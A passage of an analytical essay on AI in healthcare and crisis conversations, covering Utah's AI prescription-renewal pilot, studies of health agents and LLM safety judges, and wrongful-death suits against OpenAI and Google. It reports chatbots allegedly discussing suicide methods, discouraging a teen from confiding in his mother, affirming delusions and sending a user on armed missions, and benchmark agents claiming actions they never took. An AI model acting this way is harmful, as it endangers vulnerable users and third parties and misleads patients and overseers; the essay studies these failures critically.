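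Doctronic also says there have been no adverse events. If each renewal has a chance *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians often use 3/*n* as an upper limit when they have seen no events. For 600 renewals the limit is 0.5%, so even a perfect record can't rule out serious harm in one renewal in 200. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, Doctronic would need about 30,000 renewals without serious harm.

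Even that calculation assumes that Doctronic hears about every injury. The agreement requires it to report adverse outcomes of which it "becomes aware", and a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company. Physicians were also still approving every renewal in advance about seven months into the pilot, so the absence of reported harm partly reflects their work and is weak evidence of how the AI would do alone.

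The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state has since recruited ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's data, which should make the evaluation less dependent on Doctronic's own ratings.

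### The licensing board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It objected that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that a treatment prescribed in the past is not necessarily appropriate now.

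The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. It said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. It also complained that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. The department separately told KUER that the concerns were "rooted in misperceptions" and that state law had not required it to consult the board (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026).

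The reply is fairly convincing about the stage the pilot was in, but much less so about the later stages, because the safety it cites comes from the advance approval that the pilot is meant to phase out. The board's complaint about consultation also has some merit. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

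### What the AI can see

On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) issued a memorandum on whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's full health record. Pharmacy data can show that a patient collects a blood pressure drug every month. A full record may also show declining kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The Office conceded that these details matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

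It considered three policies. The state could require either the full record or a free video appointment with a clinician, encourage patients to accept one of these and record why any declined, or change nothing. It recommended encouragement, mainly because much ordinary prescribing also happens without a full record. Telehealth doctors often renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. A requirement would also exclude some of the people who could benefit most, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

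The comparison with ordinary practice is reasonable, but the Office also relied on a claim that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most. Its own memorandum weakens that claim. In it, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots, the Office wanted questions about bleeding before each refill, regular physician visits and current laboratory values on file. It also wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. These conditions are close to the requirement the Office had just rejected.

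Jaiswal and colleagues write in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as quoted in Nonalgorithmic, that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, an escalation rule for poor kidney function is useless if the AI has no kidney results and the patient doesn't know them.

The memorandum also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its AI.

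### A wrong renewal and a missed one

Stopping the pilot could also harm patients, because those who can't get a renewal may go without a drug that was working. The Office cites research linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. Automated renewal could probably prevent far fewer than 30% of those deaths (37,500 a year). The friction Pavelle describes includes not being able to afford the medicine, which a quicker renewal does not solve, and people who skip their medicines may also be sicker or poorer in ways that raise their risk of dying.

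The pilot's net effect depends on how many of its users would otherwise have run out of medication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% would have, and that 2% of renewals are mistakes that an ordinary doctor would have caught. The service would then cause more injuries than it prevents only if a wrong renewal were more than 2.5 times as likely to injure someone as a gap in treatment. If only 1% would have run out, it would cause more injuries than it prevents if a wrong renewal were more than half as likely to injure someone as a gap. Nobody knows the real values yet. At three months the state had only anecdotes about benefits, because it had put off most measurements of them until later stages.

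The answer will also differ by drug. A patient who runs out of apixaban may have a stroke, and one who keeps taking it despite internal bleeding may die from the bleeding. Wrongly refusing or wrongly granting a renewal of vitamin E is unlikely to matter much. A single agreement rate for all 192 entries doesn't show these differences.

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) argues that the access problems are real and that the pilot deserves analysis rather than dismissal. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that she also worries about preventive care, since a renewal visit gives a doctor a chance to notice something else. Only people who have a doctor and stop going lose that chance.

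In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello also warned of scope creep, in which approval of one use quickly leads to many more. Utah soon allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. In October 2026 the state authorised an AI system to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, with a doctor required to review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Review matters more for a new prescription than for a renewal, because no earlier clinician has decided that the drug suits the patient. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots.

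### Testing health agents without patients

Simulations can produce thousands of cases without putting anyone at risk. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,200 scenarios. The researchers work on health AI at Amazon, which sells an assistant of this kind. They gave each model 15 tools for appointments, prescriptions, video visits and patient profiles, and had it talk to a simulated patient with a realistic medical record. A panel of language models scored the conversations on 102 criteria that clinicians helped develop.

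One example in the paper shows why correct tool calls are not enough. Two imaginary agents receive the same request for an appointment, and both use the booking tools without error, so software that checks only the tool calls would score them the same. But one agent books without asking how ill the patient is, while the other asks, notices a possible drug interaction and arranges an urgent video visit.

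The models differed most on this kind of triage, with pass rates from 32% for the weakest to 88% for the strongest. Many failures came from treating a request as paperwork when the model should have asked medical questions first. In messages to patients, the weakest models also claimed to have taken actions when they had made no tool call. These false statements create a risk of injury, because a patient who believes that a renewal is on its way may wait for it until the tablets run out. On safety and on carrying out tasks correctly, the strongest models failed in only 1–3% of cases, but those failures included leaving out crisis resources in an emergency and relying on unverified tool results.

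These results are better evidence of how the models rank than of how often real patients would come to harm. The patients were simulated, and Bean and colleagues found that simulated users predicted real people's performance poorly. Human clinicians' scores matched the panel's in 79–93% of comparisons, but the study counted adjacent scores on its five-point scale as a match.

Doctronic's agreement also provides for one model to check another, with a language model reviewing every patient interaction for quality and safety. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested how well such reviews work. She took 193 correct runs, some of them scripted, of agents working with patients' records and made 416 copies with one error in each. The errors included the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, a skipped laboratory check, and an order that the agent reported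 but never placed.

Six models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately. A judge that calls everything unsafe catches every error, so Ghafouri measured the difference between two rates:

discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged

A judge that flags 80% of faulty runs and 70% of correct ones scores only 0.10. For errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged, the average results with step-by-step instructions were:

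| What the judge could see | Discrimination | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| Tool calls as well | 0.46 | 39% |
| Tool calls and the record system's responses | 0.81 | 7% |

The judges needed the patient's data as well as the agent's actions. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made the judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value, perhaps because the explanation sounded convincing. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. The original benchmark's automatic grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check.

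Together, the judges and a rule-based checker that had the full record caught 97% of the errors. But Ghafouri had used the same kind of checker to select the correct runs, and its rules cover largely the same mistakes that she then inserted. It would probably do worse on mistakes nobody had anticipated. The judges were open-weight models, several of them small, and stronger models might do better with the same information.

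Doctronic could test its physicians in a similar way, by adding fake requests with known errors to the queue of renewals awaiting approval. The share of these errors they caught would show how much protection their approval gives. An agreement rate can't show this, because a physician who approved everything without reading it would agree with the AI every time.

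## Suicidal crisis in conversation: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after telling ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts for months. ChatGPT only replied to Adam, whereas Doctronic's system in Utah can send a prescription renewal to a pharmacy. ChatGPT suggested many times that he get help but left it to him to seek it.

Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* quotes the chats at length, so readers can judge some of ChatGPT's replies for themselves. But the family's lawyers chose the extracts, and their account is still an allegation.

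### What his parents allege

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Later that autumn he told it that he felt lonely and anxious and that life seemed meaningless. In December he wrote that knowing suicide was possible calmed him. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch".

His parents allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, sometimes adding crisis resources. Once, it at first gave him crisis resources instead of answering, then answered when he gave a harmless-sounding reason for asking. In late March he told it about three suicide attempts in six days. After one attempt, it warned him that he was still in danger and suggested medical attention.

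The passages about other people are at least as troubling as the ones about methods. After Adam had a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT allegedly told him that it was "okay—and honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about his pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to. On his last night he sent a photograph of his preparations and asked whether they would work. According to the complaint, ChatGPT answered and told him it knew what he was asking.

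The parents blame changes in OpenAI's instructions to its models. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to give people who talk about suicide a space to feel heard, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". The complaint describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any talk of suicide, but the passage it quotes is narrower, since a boy who says he feels hopeless isn't requesting content that promotes self-harm.

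The complaint also links the February change to Adam's growing use of ChatGPT, which rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. Messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. If his total use also rose about tenfold, the share of his messages about self-harm may hardly have changed. He was also becoming more distressed over those months, which could explain much of the increase even without the rule change.

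### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it. The complaint supports the second point by quoting Adam as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI also said that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform, and had told ChatGPT that people he reached out to had ignored him.

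In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, so the public may eventually see much more of the record.

Estimates of how often ChatGPT directed Adam to help differ. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* cites a Washington Post analysis of Adam's account data that found 74 warnings against suicide. OpenAI's total may be higher because it includes suggestions to contact trusted people. The parents say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, so 100 referrals could have answered at most about a quarter of them.

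According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This count is misleading because it would include any referral that named the main US crisis line, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline.

The number of referrals matters less than what else the chatbot said. A school counsellor who advised a pupil to hide his feelings from his mother could not defend that advice by saying they had also given him a helpline number 100 times.

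OpenAI's filing also attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, among other things, and relied on its user agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. The claim of unforeseeable use is weak, because OpenAI had written instructions for conversations about suicide before Adam opened his account. A lawyer for the family told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous for OpenAI to shift liability.

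### Where the suit stands

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined the Raines' case with 11 others on 3 February and put them all on hold until a judge was assigned to the group. OpenAI supported the move, and the Raines, who had filed first, opposed it. The plaintiffs who had asked for coordination argued that the parties could share evidence because the cases involve the same product, and even the same version of it.

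MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by early August Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, an early step in a large group of cases. A Mondaq article by lawyers noted that the court had not resolved whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death.

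More suits followed in 2026. In June a Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general brought separate suits the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and their examples include ChatGPT assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it. The new private suits are likely to join the group of cases that includes *Raine*.

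### How a chatbot handles a crisis

Even a chatbot that can only write replies must recognise when someone is suicidal. It should then withhold information that would make an attempt more likely to be fatal, and encourage the person to contact someone who can help.

OpenAI runs separate software that scores messages and images for signs of self-harm. Of the 377 messages it allegedly flagged, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Even a rule to intervene only above 90% would have given OpenAI 23 chances to act. The photograph Adam sent on his last night scored 0%, but according to the complaint, ChatGPT's reply to it acknowledged what he was planning. The worse failure in that exchange was therefore ChatGPT's response, because the model had identified the danger that the scoring software missed. Sam Nelson's parents describe something similar, saying that ChatGPT called a combination of drugs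 dangerous and then recommended it.

In 2025, RAND, a US research organisation, tested how chatbots answer questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all generally avoided answering the most dangerous questions, such as requests for specific instructions. They were inconsistent on less extreme questions whose answers could still hurt someone.

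Those middling questions are hard for people to judge too. A student writing an essay and a person planning a suicide attempt may ask for the same statistic, and only the rest of the conversation shows which one is asking. This is a reason to judge each request in light of everything the user has already said. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told its model to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify theirs. That instruction is reasonable for a stranger's first message but makes little sense once a user has described three suicide attempts.

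Refusing to discuss suicide at all would have avoided the worst replies in Adam's chats, but it could also hurt people. One person in Chandra and colleagues' survey became more anxious after an unexplained refusal, and someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts for the first time might take "I can't answer that" as a rejection. A chatbot can refuse every question about methods and keep talking about everything else. OpenAI may have intended this with its May 2024 instruction, since it also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. If the quoted chats are accurate, the model evidently failed to do this.

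### Why long conversations are harder

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. In an example quoted by Information Age, the company said ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but "after many messages over a long period of time" it might give an answer that violates the safeguards.

A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the preceding text, which probably explains some of the problem. After hundreds of warm, accepting messages, another one is the natural continuation, even when the user has asked something dangerous, and a sudden refusal would be out of character. Developers also have fewer very long conversations to train and test on. Memory can make things worse if the model uses stored details about a user to sound closer to them. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's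 memory had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline".

The complaint compares two sets of test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% on avoiding self-harm instructions in tests with one question and one answer, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The parents conclude that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions and so missed the danger. Length alone may not explain the gap, because the second test could also have used harder conversations. Even so, a perfect score on single questions was poor evidence of how the model would respond to someone like Adam.

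Long use also raises the risk of an unsafe answer even if safeguards don't weaken. If a model answers each risky message safely with probability *r*, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in *n* messages is 1 − *r*ⁿ. For 377 messages, a model that is 99% reliable has a 98% chance of giving at least one unsafe answer, and one that is 99.9% reliable still has a 31% chance. Real failures are not independent, because an unsafe answer stays in the conversation and may make the next one more likely, and a user who gets a safe answer may rephrase the question until the model gives an unsafe one.

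GPT-4o is no longer in ChatGPT, and its 73.5% score doesn't show how current models perform. A convincing test of a current model would need conversations of hundreds of messages spread over weeks, with the memory feature on and a user whose mood and explanations change. Simulating users could make such a test affordable, but Bean and colleagues' medical trial gives reason to doubt that simulated users behave like people in trouble.

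### What 0.15% of users means

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Buffalo television station WKBW reports that OpenAI has 800 million weekly users, so the estimate amounts to 1.2 million people a week.

The number is large mainly because ChatGPT has so many users. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults say they have seriously thought about suicide in the past year. If each of them had such thoughts in only one week of the year, about 0.1% of adults would have them in any given week (5% ÷ 52). If the thoughts lasted ten weeks, the share would be about 1%. OpenAI's figure is within this range. The comparison is rough because most users live outside the United States, planning suicide is rarer than thinking about it, and many people would never mention either to a chatbot.

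The figure also depends on how accurately OpenAI can recognise these conversations. If it wrongly counted 0.1% of all users, 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes. It could also have missed many people who only hinted at their plans.

Neither the percentage nor the total is evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. People who are already suicidal may turn to it because it is free, private and available at any hour. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of its 800 million users, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year, or nearly 1,400 a week. Many would have used it in their last days because they used it every week.

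If ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate among its users by 1%, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year, but OpenAI's 0.15% figure would look the same either way. The lawsuits can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the rate either, because families don't sue when a chatbot prevents a suicide. OpenAI could learn more by introducing a new safeguard to randomly chosen groups of users at different times and comparing their outcomes, though it would rarely find out who had died.

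### Compared with what?

Reiley, whose late daughter Sophie had confided in ChatGPT, told WKBW that she can't know whether Sophie would have been more likely to confide in a person without it. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether chatbots are harmful depends on what people would have done without them. The same conversation could be better than lying awake alone but much worse than talking to a friend.

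He illustrates this with a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment. Researchers randomly assigned people with clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Symptoms improved significantly more in the Therabot group. But some research suggests that waiting for treatment can itself make people feel worse, and the benefit might have been smaller compared with a therapist or a support group. The waiting list was still the right comparison for people who would otherwise have spent those weeks waiting.

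Experiments on loneliness show the same dependence. In one, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Those who talked to GPT-3 or a stranger felt less lonely afterwards, by about the same amount, while the other two groups reported no such improvement. Tappin criticises parts of the study's design and points out that it never compared the chatbot with friends or family.

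These results make it hard to believe that talking to a chatbot about one's feelings is harmful in general. They are much less informative about suicide, because about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year and a four-week trial would need to be enormous to detect a change in that rate. The Therabot trial also tested a purpose-built chatbot, while Adam used a general-purpose one for seven months and by March was spending nearly four hours a day on it.

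Tappin's argument is correct, but it is hard to apply to Adam because his chats point to several alternatives to ChatGPT. He told ChatGPT that he lived for his family, and he thought about letting someone find out and stop him. If ChatGPT replaced a conversation with his brother or his mother, it probably did great harm. OpenAI's filing suggests other alternatives, such as a website with information about suicide or another chatbot. Compared with those, ChatGPT might have made little difference, or its repeated suggestions to get help might even have been an improvement. The alternative could also have changed from one evening to the next.

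The Raines also don't need to show that Adam would have been better off without chatbots. They say that OpenAI should have built a safer one, so the relevant comparison is between the ChatGPT he used and a version that refused to discuss methods and encouraged him to tell his mother. Tappin accepts that different goals call for different counterfactuals. He criticises a study of sycophancy for comparing a flattering chatbot only with a less flattering one, because this can't measure chatbots' effect on society. But that comparison is the right one for a company deciding how flattering to make its chatbot.

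Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot prevents 300 suicides a year and contributes to 50 others. Banning it would result in a net 250 more deaths a year. Fixing a fault responsible for 40 of the 50 would save 40 lives a year, as long as the fix did not make the chatbot less helpful to the 300. A net benefit therefore doesn't justify leaving the fault in place.

### When the system can contact someone

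Matthew Raine (2025) told a US Senate committee that the family "had no idea Adam was suicidal". Adam told ChatGPT about a suicide attempt on 22 March, 20 days before he died. A system that could message his parents might have given them nearly three weeks to get him treatment, and possibly much longer if it had acted on what he wrote in December.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after Adam's death. If OpenAI's systems detect that a teenager may be in acute distress, trained staff review the case before a parent can be notified. That review is an approval step like the one Doctronic's physicians provide. The controls work only for families who have linked their accounts, and parents who don't know anything is wrong have less reason to link them.

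An alert to a parent, like the pharmacy agent's email to a relative, starts a mixed chain. Software sends the message, and the parent then has to decide what to do.

False alarms are the most obvious difficulty. Suppose that 1.2 million of 800 million users really are in danger in a given week and that a detector catches 90% of them. The value of an alert then depends almost entirely on how often the detector is wrong about everyone else:

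| Other users wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.08 million | 8.0 million | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.08 million | 0.8 million | 57% |
| 0.01% | 1.08 million | 0.08 million | 93% |

The Raines cite OpenAI's statement that its moderation software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. If that meant an error rate of 0.2% both for users in danger and for everyone else, only about 43% of the alerts would be correct. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alerts, but they would have to read nearly 2.8 million cases a week. Most of the correct alerts would concern people who were not about to die. Even if all of the roughly 1,400 suicides expected each week were among the 1.2 million users in danger, there would be one death for about every 860 of them. The other alerts would still be useful, because people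 who would survive an attempt, or never make one, may badly need help.

A false alarm may reveal a private conversation about sexuality or abuse to a parent, and in some families the parent is the reason for the distress. The alert could say only that the teenager may need support, without quoting the chat, but even that could provoke a violent parent. Adults have a stronger claim to privacy than children. For them, it is better to alert a trusted contact they chose in advance and can change, because they have then agreed to the alert and picked someone safe. However, the most isolated people may have nobody to name. Adam told ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew about his suicide attempts.

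Alerts may also make users stop confiding in the chatbot. How much this matters depends on how much the conversations help without alerts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that chatting alone prevents an attempt by 2% of suicidal teenagers, and chatting with alerts prevents one by 12%. Alerts would then be worth having unless more than 83% of those teenagers stopped confiding in the chatbot. If the figures were 8% and 10%, alerts would do more harm than good once more than 20% stopped. Both calculations assume that teenagers who stop lose all the benefit and tell nobody else. Alerts would do better if some of them told a friend instead. Those most afraid of their parents would probably stop first. Companies should tell users about alerts before they confide anything, partly because a teenager who finds out afterwards may not trust the next adult either.

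Handing someone over to a crisis line avoids many of these problems. ChatGPT repeatedly gave Adam crisis resources, but to use them he would have had to leave the conversation and contact a stranger. A system with the right tool could offer to bring a trained counsellor into the same chat and give the counsellor a summary so that the user didn't have to start again. The user could decline if the system was wrong, so it could make the offer at the first real sign of danger and save alerts for stronger evidence. Referral to the police, which OpenAI has had to consider in cases of threatened violence, needs even stronger evidence.

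OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was working on connecting people with certified therapists, and the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the company also planned to make it easier to reach emergency services and close contacts. The Raines' suit asks for age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation in which suicide methods come up. Ending the conversation would have stopped ChatGPT from answering Adam's last questions, but it would also have left him alone in the middle of the night unless the system had first brought in someone else. Handing people over to counsellors requires enough counsellors to take the conversations. If a tenth of the 1.2 million people accepted a handover, crisis lines around the world would have to staff 120,000 more conversations every week.

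## Delusion and violence: Gavalas v. Google

Joel Gavalas sued Google on 4 March 2026, alleging that Gemini convinced his son Jonathan that it was conscious and in love with him, sent him out armed on its behalf, and then encouraged him to kill himself. Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025, about two months after he began using Gemini. In his father's account, the harm began with a false belief, whereas Adam Raine's parents accuse OpenAI of failing a boy who was already thinking about suicide.

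### What the complaint alleges

Gavalas worked in his father's debt relief business and was going through a divorce. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said Gavalas went to Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). The family claims Gemini's tone changed once he started using its voice mode, Gemini Live (Bloomberg Government, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*).

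Wallman's *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide* quotes the complaint's summary, which alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas it was a "fully-sentient ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He also came to believe that he had to lead a war to free it from "digital captivity". The ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* reports that Gemini allegedly told him that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset".

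AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* dates the alleged missions to the last three days of Gavalas's life, from 29 September to 1 October. He went to an area near Miami International Airport, about 90 minutes away, with knives and tactical gear, looking for a humanoid robot and a truck he was supposed to intercept. The lawsuit says that Gemini encouraged him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and leave no records or witnesses. 9to5Google reports that no truck appeared at the coordinates Gemini allegedly gave him.

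Gemini allegedly sent him on more missions, including one to fetch its "true body" from the same storage facility. It then described suicide as a way for his consciousness to join it and drafted a suicide note, according to the complaint. His father later found his body.

### Google's reply and the 38 flags

In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google offers its sympathies and says it designed Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. It says its models generally do well in such conversations but "are not perfect", and that in this case Gemini made clear it was AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. A Google spokesperson told the Miami Herald that the exchanges were fantasy role-playing.

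The first of these reminders, that Gemini was AI, would have done little to counter the belief the complaint describes, because Gavalas allegedly thought he was in love with a conscious AI. To contradict that belief, Gemini would have had to tell him that it was not conscious, that there was no truck and that nobody was investigating him.

The role-play defence is stronger. If Gavalas asked for a love story or a thriller, Gemini may have been following his instructions, and many people enjoy such stories without harm. But role-play is only safe while both sides treat it as fiction. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* reports that the missions came with real addresses, which a story doesn't need. By the time Gavalas was at the airport with knives, he had clearly stopped treating the role-play as fiction.

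The complaint also alleges that his account triggered 38 "sensitive query" flags for self-harm and violence and that Google never intervened. Google says Gemini gave him hotline details many times. The two sides may be describing the same events, in which software detected a dangerous message and added a phone number but no person looked at the account. Edelson told O'Brien it was unclear whether human reviewers ever saw the most alarming conversations.

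The timing of the flags matters more than the total. Google would have had weeks to notice a pattern if the 38 flags were spread over two months, but about three days if most of them came during the missions. It would also help to know how many other users collect 38 flags. If thousands of thriller writers do, the number alone is weak evidence of danger, and a reviewer would need another sign, such as a user reporting that he had arrived at a real place with a weapon.

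Google has since changed how Gemini responds to users at risk, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. Better crisis referrals might help someone in Gavalas's position on the last day, but it isn't clear they would have interrupted the missions, which were about rescuing someone else.

In May 2026 Google asked the federal court in San Jose to dismiss the suit. It argued that the family talks about design but bases its claims on what the chatbot said, and that product liability law does not suit ideas and their effect on listeners, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). The family replied in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026) reports. The judge had not decided the motion at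 that point. In January Google had settled several suits over a companion chatbot without admitting liability (Fortune, 2026), so those cases produced no ruling on the question.

### A person in place of the tools

Gemini could not drive to Miami or stop a truck. Each physical step in the alleged plot depended on Gavalas deciding to take it, so the case is a text chain.

The alleged exchange still resembles an agent's loop, with Gavalas doing the work of the agent's tools. Gemini described a mission, Gavalas carried it out and found nothing, and Gemini gave him another. Needing a person to act usually offers some protection, but someone who believes that his wife is a prisoner and that the government is after him has little reason to stop and is more likely to follow the next instruction. In the product formula, a delusion can raise the chance that someone acts on a dangerous output towards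 that of an agent with no approval step.

The empty site should have been a strong reason for doubt. A software tool that found no truck would have returned an error, and a well-designed agent would have stopped or asked for help. But according to the complaint, Gavalas went on to further missions. It was lucky that Gemini had apparently invented the truck. If a real truck matching the description had driven past, its driver would have been a third party who knew nothing about the conversation.

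### The killing of Suzanne Adams

On 5 August 2025, two months before Gavalas died, another chatbot user, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at her home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself. Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology marketing executive, had come to believe that she was spying on him and trying to poison him.

Soelberg posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT on YouTube and Instagram, so the public record does not depend entirely on a lawsuit. He called the chatbot "Bobby" and considered it his best friend. He often asked it what ordinary objects meant. When he described new packaging on a vodka bottle as a sign of poisoning, ChatGPT replied that this fitted a covert attempt to kill him. It said that a receipt for Chinese food contained symbols connected to his mother and a demon. It accepted his claim that his mother had put drugs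 in his car's air vents, and it suggested ways to test whether she was a spy. It told him that he was not insane and that his risk of delusion was "near zero".

In December 2025, Adams's estate sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents the estate and the Gavalas and Raine families, describes the suit as the first wrongful death case to link an AI chatbot to a homicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking and built a world of conspiracies out of it. The San Francisco Superior Court order that coordinated *Raine* with other ChatGPT cases also lists this suit.

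Adams was a third party. She had no way of knowing what ChatGPT was telling her son, unless she had come across his videos.

### Starting, strengthening and directing

The lawsuits and press coverage tend to conflate three claims that each need different evidence. A chatbot might start a delusion in someone who didn't have one, strengthen an existing delusion, or direct a deluded person towards a particular act.

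**Starting** a delusion is the hardest to prove. The Decoder reports that Gavalas had no documented history of mental health problems, and that his alleged beliefs developed within two months of his first conversations with Gemini. This suggests Gemini may have started them, but many people have undocumented problems, and he was going through a divorce. People also develop psychosis without using chatbots. If one adult in 5,000 did so each year (an invented figure), about 160,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would become psychotic annually even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many of them would talk to it about their new beliefs.

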